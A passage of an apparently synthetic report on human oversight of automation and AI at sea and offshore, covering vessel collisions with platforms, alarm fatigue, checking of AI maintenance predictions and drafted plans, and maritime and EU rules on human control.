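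At 01:04, a screen showed faults in the system that protects the ship against a blackout. The engineer on watch did not consider them critical. From 01:14 to 01:49, dynamic positioning (DP) alarms kept appearing, and the crew acknowledged each one. More than 20 came within about 45 minutes. The crew were used to these alarms, and the supplier had reportedly attributed some of the frequent types to electrical noise from a battery pack installed the year before.

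At 01:49 the crew set the system to move *Sjoborg* six metres forward, and two of the ship's three bow thrusters stopped. The ship lost position about a minute later. The chief officer tried to take partial manual control, but within another minute the mast had hit the platform's lifeboat station. The captain reached the bridge as the stern struck a concrete shaft. He switched to full manual control and slowly moved the ship clear. Because the collision reduced lifeboat capacity, helicopters evacuated 218 of the 276 people on the platform.

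A faster operator might not have prevented this. A faulty or wrongly fitted component had disrupted a network, so the ship's systems limited every thruster to 10–15 percent of maximum power. Engineers did not restore normal power until 04:13, so the captain presumably moved the ship away with much reduced thrust. Petroleumstilsynet counts his switch to manual control among the barriers that worked, although by then it could only limit the damage.

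The crew had far more time before the thrusters stopped. Under the ship's operating guideline, they should have gone to an "advisory" level after several of the alarms they received, but they did not. That level meant assessing the situation and informing the captain, the chief engineer and Equinor, the platform's operator. One alarm appeared seven times in half an hour, warning that after the worst single failure the batteries could not supply power for the 13 minutes allowed to finish the job safely. But the advisory level did not require the crew to stop unloading. If they had followed the guideline, more people would have been involved in the decision 45 minutes before the collision, but those people might still have accepted the explanation about electrical noise.

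Petroleumstilsynet says the direct causes were the lack of thrust and the position on the windward side. It thinks the number and frequency of alarms affected how the crew interpreted them, but does not attribute the collision to overreliance on automation. It also found that a technical failure and a programming error had kept one critical alarm from reaching the crew, but did not conclude whether that alarm would have changed the outcome. The investigators did not examine the equipment themselves and took the fault sequence from Equinor's investigation.

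*Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lists the collision among accidents in which cognitive challenges were key factors and which better use of human-factors expertise in design could have prevented. That is plausible for the alarms, but it is much more doubtful that a clearer alarm display would have saved the ship once its thrusters were limited.

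### The Big Orange XVIII collision in 2009

The well-service vessel *Big Orange XVIII* hit an unmanned platform in the Ekofisk field on 8 June 2009 because its captain did not know that the autopilot was on. According to the investigation report that Havtil publishes, he had been steering by hand towards another platform when the telephone rang in the next room. He switched to autopilot, spoke for about 30 seconds and did not switch the autopilot off when he returned.

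About ten minutes later he slowed to turn and found the ship did not respond. He rotated the main thrusters and ordered full reverse. But the autopilot had locked the thrusters to the set heading, so the extra power drove the ship forward faster. He thought the steering had failed and activated the emergency steering. The ship passed under a bridge between two structures, cleared an accommodation rig by an estimated 4 to 10 metres, and hit the platform at about 9.7 knots. Nobody was hurt.

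The captain had about four minutes between noticing the problem and the collision, which is within Johnsen and Park's range. More time might have helped, but he needed to know which system was in control. An autopilot that disconnected or sounded an alarm when someone moved the manual controls would probably have helped him more than another minute.

Several checks should have caught the mistake earlier. On the checklist for entering the safety zone, the crew had ticked that the autopilot was off and the manoeuvring systems had been tested, but they had not done all the checks they ticked. The staff on watch at Ekofisk Radar, which monitors vessels around the field, did not react when the ship exceeded the 8-knot speed limit, and they let it enter the zone without confirming that the required checks had been done. The second mate was on his first trip aboard and had not received the training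 that company procedures required. The crew had also not complied with the rules on rest.

The 2009 collision resulted from a misunderstanding of what the automation was doing, not from a failure of dynamic positioning or from following bad advice. A similar accident had happened in 2004, when the supply vessel *Far Symphony* hit a drilling rig with its autopilot on while the officer in charge was convinced it was off. The investigators of the 2009 collision had no mandate to analyse how people, technology and organisation interacted, so their report is better evidence of what happened than of why the captain's attention slipped.

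### What the collision record can and cannot show

Vessels have repeatedly collided with offshore installations. Ekofisk Industriminne, a history website about the Ekofisk field, lists five that struck the field's facilities within about five years, starting in 2005. The list does not show how many of these collisions involved automation, and early explanations can be wrong. Offshore's *PSA investigating Big Orange XVIII vessel collision with Ekofisk platform* (2009) attributed the Big Orange XVIII collision to an engine breakdown. When another vessel hit an Ekofisk platform in October 2025, Offshore's *Vessel collision shuts down Ekofisk 2/4 K platform in Norwegian North Sea* reported an investigation into the weather, navigation data and compliance with the safety zone. It gave no cause, so it is too early to count the collision as a failure of either people or automation.

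Incidents in which a vessel loses position without hitting anything could provide better evidence about takeovers, since they would include the successful ones. Equinor began reviewing its earlier DP incidents in autumn 2018, before the *Sjoborg* collision. Petroleumstilsynet reports that many of the review's recommendations matched those Equinor made after the collision, and that the company planned to start implementing them in autumn 2019. This suggests that Equinor already knew about some of the weaknesses. But the investigation report gives neither the number of incidents nor the hours of operation, so it cannot show how often operators recover in time. Working that out would require the times of the first warning and the operator's action, as well as the thrust available, for each incident.

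### Gaining time before the failure

If a person cannot respond in the seconds available, the system can act first. Saghafian and colleagues describe an automated petroleum system that warns the operator as the process nears a limit and allows manual intervention, but acts by itself once the process passes a safe margin. A vessel could similarly thrust away from the platform automatically. It would need a separate measurement of its distance from it, though, because automatic thrust based on a false position could cause a drive-off.

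Companies can also restrict what the software may do. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of autonomous decisions to match what human supervisors can handle. In the 15-metre example, halving the maximum acceleration the software can command, along with the braking, raises the time after the alarm from 6.4 to 9 seconds. The gain is modest, and limiting thrust makes a vessel less able to hold its position in a strong wind; *Sjoborg* hit the platform because its thrusters had too little power.

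Choosing a better place to work may gain more time. On the sheltered side of a platform, a vessel that loses power usually drifts away from it, which gives the crew minutes to find the fault. DNV (2024) includes operational restrictions of this general kind among the barriers for safe use of AI. The crew cannot always work on the sheltered side, because cranes and hose connections may be on the exposed side. Equinor considered *Sjoborg*'s position consistent with the industry guideline. The sheltered side does not protect against a drive-off. That protection comes from distance, so the crew should move the vessel back out whenever crane work does not require it to be close.

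## Whether checking catches errors in maintenance predictions and generated plans

An engineer who receives a maintenance prediction, or a planner who receives a draft drilling plan, usually has hours or days to act, whereas an operator whose vessel is driving towards a platform may have only seconds. Hours or days are long enough to catch a mistake, but people may not use the time to check, and those who do may rely on the same data that caused the software's error.

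### From a sensor reading to a work order

Predictive maintenance starts with a baseline, a record of how a machine runs when it is working normally. On a seawater pump, for example, sensors measure vibration, temperature and pressure, and the software checks for readings that differ from the baseline. On an offshore platform, the company can then send a technician to investigate or service the equipment, as JPT's *Condition Based Maintenance Helps Develop North Sea Low Manned Platform* describes. If the machine needs a repair, a planner decides how urgent it is, makes sure the part is available and issues a work order with the crew's instructions and schedule.

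The software may also estimate how long the machine will last. The simplest method extends the recent trend in a straight line:

remaining life = (level at which the machine fails − present level) ÷ increase per week

Suppose the pump's vibration has reached 4 millimetres per second and is rising by 0.25 a week, and engineers expect the bearing to fail at 7. A straight-line projection gives 12 weeks until failure. Machine-learned models use patterns from past failures instead of a straight line, but they depend on the same readings.

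*The future of condition based monitoring* (Oldfield, McMonies and Haig, 2022) lists the requirements for condition-based maintenance to work. The failure must have a clear warning sign, and the time between that sign and the breakdown must be fairly consistent. Someone must also take measurements at intervals shorter than that time. If a bearing always gives eight weeks' warning, a reading every four weeks leaves at least four weeks to order a replacement. If the warning varies between two weeks and fourteen, the bearing may fail between two readings. Continuous sensors would catch the short warning, but the planner still wouldn't know whether to schedule the repair for this week or next month.

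### What misleads the prediction

A faulty sensor can make the estimate wrong but still plausible. If the pump's sensor reads 10 percent low, the software records a vibration of 3.6 that is rising by 0.225 a week, and it predicts 15 weeks instead of 12. Some errors also vary with temperature or humidity, so averaging more readings may not remove them. Oldfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a small measurement error may leave condition monitoring no better than servicing at fixed intervals.

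Changes in operating conditions can also be mistaken for changes in a machine's health. A pump may vibrate less when the ship slows down, even though its bearing is no better. Researchers often develop their models on a single machine under controlled conditions, but a submarine gearbox's vibration also depends on the rest of the drive train, the oil and the temperature of the compartment. Oldfield and colleagues discuss a study of naval propulsion that used data from a frigate simulator, with calm water and perfect measurements. Its results may not hold for a real frigate in a swell.

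A sudden shock, such as a rope caught in a propeller, can also break a part that was healthy an hour earlier. If shocks cause most of a part's failures, monitoring its gradual wear is of little use.

Markussen and colleagues note that companies often have plenty of data from normal operation but little from the faults they want to predict. Good maintenance can make the shortage worse. If the crew replaces every bearing that the software flags, nobody finds out which would have failed, and a later model trained on those records may reproduce the earlier model's mistakes. Developers can add artificial data, but doing this repeatedly may make the model's results converge until they are useless.

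### Whether the engineer should keep the decision

Markussen and colleagues give the example of an offshore drilling platform where sensors continuously monitor the critical drilling equipment and software learns from old maintenance reports, breakdowns and unusual readings. The software predicts failures and proposes a schedule with fewer unnecessary inspections. The expected benefits are fewer accidents, less downtime and lower costs. Because the example describes no particular platform and includes no measurements, it is better evidence of the benefits companies hope for than of actual results.

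Markussen and colleagues list false alarms and missed faults among the challenges, and consider them particularly critical if the software also sets the maintenance intervals. A missed fault can then also postpone the inspection that would have found it.

They also warn that companies may use continuous monitoring as an argument for testing equipment less often. For a safety device that normally stands idle, such as a shutdown valve, the effect is easy to estimate:

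share of time the device is broken without anyone knowing ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the valve fails unnoticed once in 20 years on average, it is out of action about 2.5 percent of the time when the crew tests it every year and about 5 percent when they test it every two years. Monitoring justifies the longer interval only if it would reveal the same faults as the test, and a valve that has seized open may produce no unusual vibration or heat.

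Oldfield and colleagues argue that engineers on complex vessels must be able to understand the software's recommendations and overrule them. One of the three worked for the Royal Navy. Their main example is the nuclear submarine, where there is little room for backup systems and the crew know the feel of the valves and connections. They distinguish the limit that regulators set for a machine from the higher limit at which it breaks. Software that follows the regulatory limit might recommend a shutdown when the vessel needs the machine to escape a greater danger and the engineer knows it can safely run for another day.

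Oldfield and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from aircraft, especially the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Flight-control software acted on a false reading from a failed sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots the software existed until after the first crash. Oldfield and colleagues call this software AI, although it followed fixed rules. They acknowledge that errors in control are more acutely dangerous than errors in maintenance. The crashes are therefore better evidence about false sensor data and poorly informed users than about maintenance recommendations, which an engineer usually has time to reject.

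Engineers can also overrule a correct warning, and pressure to keep a ship running may encourage them to. Oldfield and colleagues still accept that monitoring can suit wind farms, which have many turbines and nobody close by, as long as overall maintenance improves enough to justify the occasional error. In an interview with Havtil, Jan Tore Ludvigsen of Equinor says he thinks AI is better at finding patterns in large amounts of data, and people are better at understanding the context. A submarine engineer's decision often depends on context that the sensors don't measure.

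### Why crews ignore alarms and trust "healthy" verdicts

How accurate a maintenance system appears depends heavily on which of its outputs an engineer sees. Suppose the software performs 10,000 checks and a real fault is present in 100 of them. It detects 90 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the checks on healthy machines.

| Software's verdict | Machine has a fault | Machine is healthy | Total |
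|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| "Healthy" | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are real. Healthy machines outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even software with a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. An engineer who opens 13 machines because of alarms will find nothing wrong with about 11. After a few months of this, many engineers will respond to alarms more slowly.

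The alarms are still useful. About 1 in 6.5 machines with an alarm has a fault, compared with 1 in 100 machines overall, so a crew that investigates alarms finds faults far more efficiently than one that opens machines at random. Engineers who ignore half of the alarms at random leave 45 real faults in place, more than four times as many as the software missed. But investigating alarms also carries a risk, because unnecessary work can damage a healthy machine.

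The company can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm limit. If this cuts the false alarm rate to 1 percent and the detection rate to 70 percent, the crew gets 169 alarms instead of 585, and 41 percent of them are real. However, the software misses 30 faults instead of 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the original 585 alarms the crew was ignoring.

The "healthy" verdicts create the opposite problem. The software gets 9,405 of the 9,415 right, or 99.9 percent, so an engineer who inspected ten of these machines a week would find a missed fault about once every two years. With so few faults to find, most people would stop inspecting, which would be reasonable for any one machine. But the ten faulty machines would then keep running until they broke down or someone happened to notice the faults, and these missed faults are omission errors.

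Suppose that, out of 100 faults, the software finds 90 and the crew's ordinary rounds would independently find 60. The rounds alone would miss 40 faults, the software alone would miss 10, and the two together would miss 4. A company that replaces the rounds with the software would therefore miss fewer faults than it did with rounds alone, which is a strong argument for the technology. But the company would lose most of its protection if the software got worse.

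A decline in the detection rate can be hard to see. If the rate falls from 90 to 50 percent because the ship has changed its fuel or usual speed, missed faults rise from 10 to 50. An engineer watching the screen would probably not notice, because alarms drop only from 585 to 545 and 99.5 percent of the "healthy" verdicts are still right.

To find the missed faults, the crew needs evidence from outside the system. A handheld meter, an oil sample or a few minutes beside the pump might reveal a fault that the vibration trend doesn't show because the sensor is wrong. Engineers who have relied only on alarms for years may be less able to recognise a fault by listening to the pump. An easier method is to compare the software's latest prediction with what engineers find whenever they open a machine for another reason. Over time, this gives the company an estimate of how many faults the software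 misses.

### How a language model drafts a plan

A maintenance prediction is a single claim that an engineer can test, whereas a generated plan may contain dozens of claims. The planner describes the job to a language model and either supplies some documents or connects the model to a tool that searches the company's files for relevant passages. The model then writes the plan a word or part of a word at a time, each time adding a likely continuation of the instructions, the documents and the text so far. This basic process does not guarantee that the plan covers everything the job needs.

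A drilling plan may include the depth of each section, the density of the drilling fluid, the order of operations and the response to a pressure change. A passage plan gives the waypoints, depths, tides and the places where the ship can turn back. A risk assessment lists the hazards of a job, how likely and serious they are, and the measures that will control them.

Halliburton, an oil services company, already uses language processing to find useful design features in notes from past wells and to extract relevant sections from industry standards, according to OEDigital's *AI & Offshore Energy*. *GenAI Agents in Drilling Process Orchestration*, a blog post from SLB, another oil services company, raises the possibility of directing drilling automation through procedures written in ordinary language, but notes that procedures vary from well to well, even within one company. A new plan based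 on an old procedure may therefore omit a step that the earlier well did not need but the new one does.

In the made-up well described earlier, drilling fluid that is 2 percent too light lets oil or gas in when the pumps stop. Suppose a draft plan gives the correct density but leaves out the instruction to measure it before stopping the pumps. A reviewer could catch a wrong density by comparing it with the pressure calculation, but a missing step leaves no text to check. Similarly, every waypoint in a passage plan may be correct, but if nobody gave the model that morning's navigational warnings, the plan will not mention the ship laying cable across the route.

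A language model can make an incomplete plan look complete. People leave things out too, but a colleague's unfinished draft often has gaps or notes that show where the work stopped, and the reviewer can ask what the colleague considered and rejected. If the reviewer asks the model whether anything is missing, the answer may be useful, but it comes from the same model and possibly the same incomplete documents. Markussen and colleagues warn that the realistic language of generated plans can make people more inclined to agree with them than to examine them critically.

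They want people with relevant expertise to verify AI-generated procedures and specifications, and they fear that companies will let this checking become too weak. Their own report was partly an example of this practice, since they used a language model in preparing it and say that people reviewed everything in the final version.

### What a reviewer adds to a finished draft

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a mathematical model of expert review of an AI-generated hazard analysis, a list of the ways a system could cause harm. Reviewers who start from the draft tend to think in its categories. They spend most of their time verifying the hazards it lists, and they may doubt a hazard they identified themselves because the AI did not mention it. Managers may also shorten the review because the draft took only minutes to produce.

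In the model, the expected share of hazards found is

*A* + (1 − *A*) × *H* × *c* × *s* × *k* × *t*

where *A* is the share the AI finds and *H* the share the expert would find alone. The other four terms reduce the expert's contribution. They are the share of possible hazards that the draft's categories leave within reach (*c*), the share of effort left for searching (*s*), the share of the expert's own findings that survive self-doubt (*k*) and the share of the usual time that remains (*t*). With Siddique's example values, this gives

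0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.68.

The expert alone would have found 85 percent of the hazards but finds only 68 percent when starting from the draft. If the expert makes a complete analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing, the model predicts 90 percent. Supporters of judging first recommend this order for bridge crews.

Siddique chose the values for illustration and did not measure them. The comparison assumes that the expert who works first has the full time, while the reviewer has 40 percent less. If both have 40 percent less, the same formulas give 67 percent for working first and 68 percent for reviewing the draft, so working first no longer has an advantage. If both have the full time, working first gives 90 percent and reviewing gives 70 percent. A company that has its experts work first but still cuts their hours may therefore gain nothing from the change.

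The result also depends on how many hazards the AI finds. By Siddique's formula, a reviewer who starts from the AI's draft does as well as an expert working alone once the AI finds about 84 percent of them. (The paper gives 74 percent, which does not follow from its own formula.) A better language model could pass that threshold, and starting from its draft would then do no harm on average. But the company would need to know that the model had passed it for this kind of job. The company couldn't tell this from the finished document, because a thorough analysis and a carelessly approved draft may look the same.

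### NORCE's planning scenario and a test on drilling records

In NORCE's remaining "what if" scenario, a planning tool built on a language model generates a plan that contains errors, and people use it incorrectly because they do not understand the model's limitations. Like the two drilling scenarios, it is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that a generated plan has caused an accident.

NORCE's Rodica Mihai told Havtil that systems with different data and models may assess the same situation differently, and she asks how software could detect and flag such conflicts. For a drilling plan, a separate physical calculation could test whether the proposed fluid density keeps the pressure within its limits. This would catch a wrong number even if the reviewer was tired, but it would miss an omitted instruction unless the checking software also had a list of the steps every such plan must contain.

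Recent work on drilling records suggests how AI answers could be made easier to check. *TADI* (Lu, 2026) describes an agent that uses a language model and 12 specialised tools to answer questions about the Volve field in the North Sea. The agent combines drilling measurements with daily reports, and its software read all 1,759 report files without a processing error. Lu also proposes a score that is higher when an answer includes measurements, sourced quotations and the required sections.

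Quotations are an improvement over unsupported text because an engineer can open the report behind each one and check whether it supports the answer. But an answer could score well and still omit a report that contradicts it. The Volve records used three incompatible ways of naming wells. Lu's system handles all three, but a system that recognised only two could miss relevant reports and still produce an answer with many quotations.

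Lu built the system and also evaluated it, partly through case studies. The system analyses past operations rather than writing new plans, and reading every file correctly does not guarantee correct answers. The results are encouraging for making answers easier to check, but they do not include an error rate for generated drilling plans.

Siddique also reviews tests of language models on hazard analysis, mostly from 2023 to 2025. In these tests, the models produced useful ideas mixed with generic or incorrect ones. Newer models may perform quite differently, so the error rates in those tests are a poor guide to what a planner would get today.

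### How much maritime staff say they check

In a press release published by The Maritime Executive, Marcura reports that 63 percent of the maritime professionals in its 2026 survey with Thetius use AI every day, and that 55 percent spend at least an hour a week checking or correcting its output. Almost one in five spend five hours or more. Even so, 85 percent say AI saves them time overall.

These answers suggest that many people check, and most respondents say they find errors at least sometimes. But the survey measured time and opinions, not how many errors people caught, and someone may spend an hour correcting dates and wording rather than looking for a missing clause. For important business decisions, about 70 percent say they would check the AI's advice every time.

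Marcura sells AI software, so it has an interest in presenting checking as a burden that better products can reduce, and its press release calls checking a "verification tax". The questions and examples are mainly commercial, such as reviewing the contract under which a company hires a ship. An overlooked clause may cost a lot of money, but a planner can often correct the mistake before anyone signs. The results are less relevant to engineers or drilling crews, and the press release does not give the number of respondents.

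The figures on agents, which act rather than only advise, are more worrying. Some 72 percent of respondents say their organisations use, pilot or plan to use them, but only 15 percent call their governance ready. The share already using agents is smaller than 72 percent, because that figure includes companies that have only made plans. Yagnamurthy (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, adds that 35 percent report having a formal AI policy and 25 percent say their organisation has one that people follow.

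*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that companies now expect the person in the loop to do several jobs, including preventing unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorising consequential actions, as in debates about autonomous weapons. A planner who approves an agent's request to postpone a pump overhaul has authorised the action, but to prevent harm, the planner would also have to find out whether the delay is safe.

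### When it is safe to check less

Marcura argues for proportionate checking, which keeps human review where a mistake would be serious and reduces it elsewhere as the system proves reliable. This is sensible in principle, because an engineer who spends the morning confirming that cabin fans are in good condition has less time to check the fire pump.

In the maintenance example, suppose an inspection costs $200 and always finds any fault. About one "healthy" verdict in 940 is wrong, so inspecting a machine pays only if its failure would cost more than about $188,000. The failure of a cabin fan would cost far less, while that of a fire pump may easily cost more. But this threshold depends on the software's detection rate. If detection has fallen to 50 percent without anyone noticing, one verdict in 189 is wrong, and inspection pays for any failure that would cost more than about $38,000. Many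 machines that the company had stopped inspecting would then be worth inspecting.

Yagnamurthy wants companies to use real cases to establish reliability separately for each task, rather than assume it for a whole system. That is better than general trust, but 47 percent of respondents said they would check much less, or stop checking, once an output had proved reliable. Proving reliability takes more cases than most people would guess. After fifty faultless drafts in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even that limit assumes that the next job resembles the previous fifty and that the supplier has not changed the model.

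A more serious problem is that a company may measure a model's reliability using the same reviews that overlook omissions. Suppose a language model drafts 100 plans and ten of them lack an important step. The reviewers concentrate on what the plans contain and notice only two of the omissions. The company then records 98 good drafts, although only 90 were good. If managers use this record to justify less checking, reviewers will notice even fewer omissions and the recorded reliability will rise.

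To avoid this, someone has to decide what a plan should contain before seeing the draft. A drilling engineer could list the critical steps for a sample of jobs, then compare the list with the model's draft. This takes longer than reading the draft, so a company might do it for every high-risk well but only one routine job in twenty.

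## What the rules require of the person in charge

A planner who approves an AI-generated plan may have to answer for a missing step that was hard to spot. Officers and masters are similarly responsible for the ship under the rules at sea, whether or not a computer advised them. The rules for ordinary ships contain little about what a person needs in order to judge such advice. The newest rules, for autonomous ships, contain much more, but they are not yet binding.

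### The lookout duty on an ordinary ship

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the conditions. The lookout must be good enough for a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision.

The COLREGs date from 1972 and do not mention AI. But an AI assistant that works and suits the conditions is very probably one of the "available means" that Rule 5 requires for keeping a lookout, so an officer who dismisses its warning without checking may breach the rule. An officer who watches only the assistant's list of vessels may also breach it, even if the list is correct, because the equipment is meant to add to sight and hearing.

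Rule 7 covers disagreements between sources. If there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, the officer must act as if it does, and must not make assumptions from scanty information. If the assistant labels a ship as routine but the ship's compass bearing hardly changes, the officer has reason for doubt and must treat the ship as a danger. The same applies if the assistant gives a warning that the officer cannot yet confirm by radar. The officer must therefore go by whichever source indicates danger, although the rule does not specify which way to turn.

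This rule is sensible for an officer who notices the conflict, but it helps much less if the officer relies too heavily on the assistant, because a reassuring label can remove the doubt that would have triggered the rule.

Under Rule 2, nothing in the COLREGs excuses the owner, master or crew from the consequences of failing to comply with them, or of neglecting a precaution that ordinary good seamanship requires. Following a computer's recommendation is therefore a poor defence for an officer. The rule also applies to the owner, who may share the blame for leaving a tired officer alone with a badly adjusted system.

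The STCW Code makes the officer of the watch the master's representative, with primary responsibility for safe navigation. Even with the master on the bridge, the officer stays responsible until the master expressly takes over and both understand this. Software cannot take over responsibility in this way, so an officer who lets it choose the course is still responsible.

The master has legal authority to reject advice. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), neither the owner nor the company that hires the ship may prevent a decision the master considers necessary for safety or the marine environment. A master can therefore refuse a route planned by the office's software. This may still be difficult if the master has to explain every refusal to managers who see only the extra fuel cost.

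### Which ships the MASS Code covers

IMO adopted the MASS Code as resolution MSC.595(111) in May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not binding, so its provisions use "should" rather than "must". It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS that have autonomous or remotely operated functions, and to the remote operations centres ashore that control them. According to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the ships covered are cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The Code excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft, and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable.

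The MASS Code's definitions do not make it entirely clear whether the Code applies to an ordinary ship that only uses AI advice. The Code calls equipment autonomous if it can determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. Control actions include gathering and analysing information as well as making decisions and carrying them out. Read literally, this definition could include an AI lookout that detects and ranks vessels by itself. Georgios Kasimatis of DNV also mentions decision support at one end of the range of operations that the Code reflects (*What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*).

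But the Code applies only when the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship with an officer on the bridge who uses AI advice can comply with SOLAS and the COLREGs as they stand, and the Code's preamble excludes ships that merely have enhanced automation. The Code therefore probably does not apply to ships that use AI only for advice. The answer is less clear for a product that can also steer the ship, as one version of Robosys's Voyager 100 does, and the flag state would have to decide whether the Code applies.

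The officers most likely to use AI today therefore gain little from the Code's provisions on human control, unless their companies choose to adopt them.

### What the Code requires for human control

Everyone responsible for managing an autonomous ship's operations should be able to supervise the system, understand its outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. Software should let them check its accuracy at any time and take over quickly enough to minimise risk.

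The Code gives no figure for "ample time". Johnsen and Park's estimate of two to ten minutes for an unexpected situation could serve as a starting point. A ship at 12 knots covers between 0.4 and 2 nautical miles in that time, which may be acceptable in open water but not in a narrow channel. To give the phrase practical meaning, a flag state will have to set a time for each operation when it approves the ship.

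Another provision says that crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between requiring human oversight and defining autonomy as operation without human intervention. Friedman was working from a draft, and the adopted definition describes how equipment can act under specified conditions, which is compatible with a person being able to stop it. The provision is still difficult to meet in practice. Critics of human monitoring would say that nobody can promise to be ready after hours of watching a system that works.

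In addition to the person in charge, the Code's risk assessment calls for safeguards that consist mainly of independent layers. One of these is a fallback state, which the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. For example, a ship that loses its link to shore might slow down and hold its position. The fallback state should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment until normal operation resumes, and the ship should be able to alert its crew and remote operators that it has entered this state. Like the temporary safe state in drilling, the fallback state helps an operator only if it lasts long enough.

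Under the Code, the navigation override should be simple, act immediately and be independent of the system it controls. This addresses Markussen and colleagues' objection to overrides that share the AI's hardware. To limit excessive alarms, each situation should produce only one alert where practicable, and the alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do.

The master should verify that every voyage plan and every change to it is correct, then approve it. A similar check might have prevented the *Muros* grounding, where the master never saw the revised route. But the Code does not specify how thorough the verification must be.

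### How a master can command a ship from shore

A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times, in every mode of operation. The master can be in a remote operations centre only if nobody is on board. If crew or other people are on board, the master should be too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.

Before taking command from or within a remote centre, the new master should have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. The equipment should prevent two locations from having control at once, and show people ashore and on board which one has it. The captain of *Big Orange XVIII* lacked similar information, as he did not realise that the autopilot was still on.

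Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those STCW requires, as well as additional training in remote work. Companies should involve them in testing the systems under realistic conditions before certification. The centre they work from needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and if a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may have to review its approval.

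That review matters because problems on different ships can overlap. Suppose one operator supervises six ships, each of which needs help once a day on average, at random times, for 10 minutes. When one ship calls, the chance that another is already receiving help is about

5 × 10 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes = 3.5 percent.

The six ships make 2,190 calls a year, so about 76 calls would overlap. Fog or a failed communications link could affect several ships at once and produce far more overlapping calls. The Code calls for a way to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation, but this helps only if a qualified operator is free to staff it.

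The Code is stronger on records, requiring that systems should keep data for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. Investigators should have access to this data. The SOLAS requirements for voyage data recorders should apply to every ship under the Code. If owners of ordinary ships recorded AI recommendations in the same way, investigators would no longer have to guess what the officer had seen.

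### The path to a binding code

IMO plans to use the voluntary period to gather experience. It plans to work on a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

In May, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee asked its working group to draft a framework for this experience-building phase if time permitted, but the group ran out of time. The committee then invited proposals for its next session, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so the committee has not yet decided what the phase will measure.

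The committee has already postponed some of the questions most relevant to overreliance. Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, but the committee preferred to consider this during the experience-building phase. It also saw no need yet for separate provisions on how masters may delegate their duties. The Cook Islands thought the draft gave too little attention to the human element. Another view was that the 2030 deadline should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

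Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, a researcher in the law of the sea, wants the phase to test difficult cases such as transfers of command, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override a system under time pressure (*The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*). He thinks near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than voyages without accidents.

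If a person has to take over on one voyage in 100, 1,000 voyages will include only about ten takeovers. Even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate for takeovers could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A thousand safe voyages would therefore provide little evidence of how reliably people take over when needed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly if it provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

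Naming the problem is useful because a supplier can then hardly claim that nobody foresaw it. Critics object that awareness alone does not remove the bias, and the experiments support them. Students in the Caskade tests knew the aid could be wrong but still often followed its wrong advice. Seeing an aid fail in training did help Manzey and colleagues' participants. A warning in the manual may therefore help much less than an hour of practice in which the aid gives wrong advice.

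Beyond awareness, the Act sets a general requirement in Article 14 that people can oversee the system effectively, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A strict regulator could use these provisions to demand evidence that users catch mistakes, while a lenient one might accept a warning and a stop button.

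Article 14 hardly applies on a ship's bridge at present. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to equipment covered by the EU's marine equipment directive. Instead, under Article 105, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment with AI safety components. Article 14 may therefore influence future equipment without directly binding its makers. An AI lookout aid that does not count as marine equipment may not be covered even indirectly, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not shipping.

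Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to an offshore installation depends on what the AI does and where it is used. Some EU product laws that trigger the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on pressure equipment, may apply on a fixed platform but exclude mobile offshore units. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes safety components in the supply of gas, but it is unclear how much offshore production this covers. A drilling adviser or planning tool will often fall outside both categories. Norway is outside the EU, and its government has maintained that the agreement through which it adopts EU market rules does not extend to the continental shelf, so Article 14 may not apply to installations there.

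The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Article 14 duties to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How Havtil applies existing rules to AI

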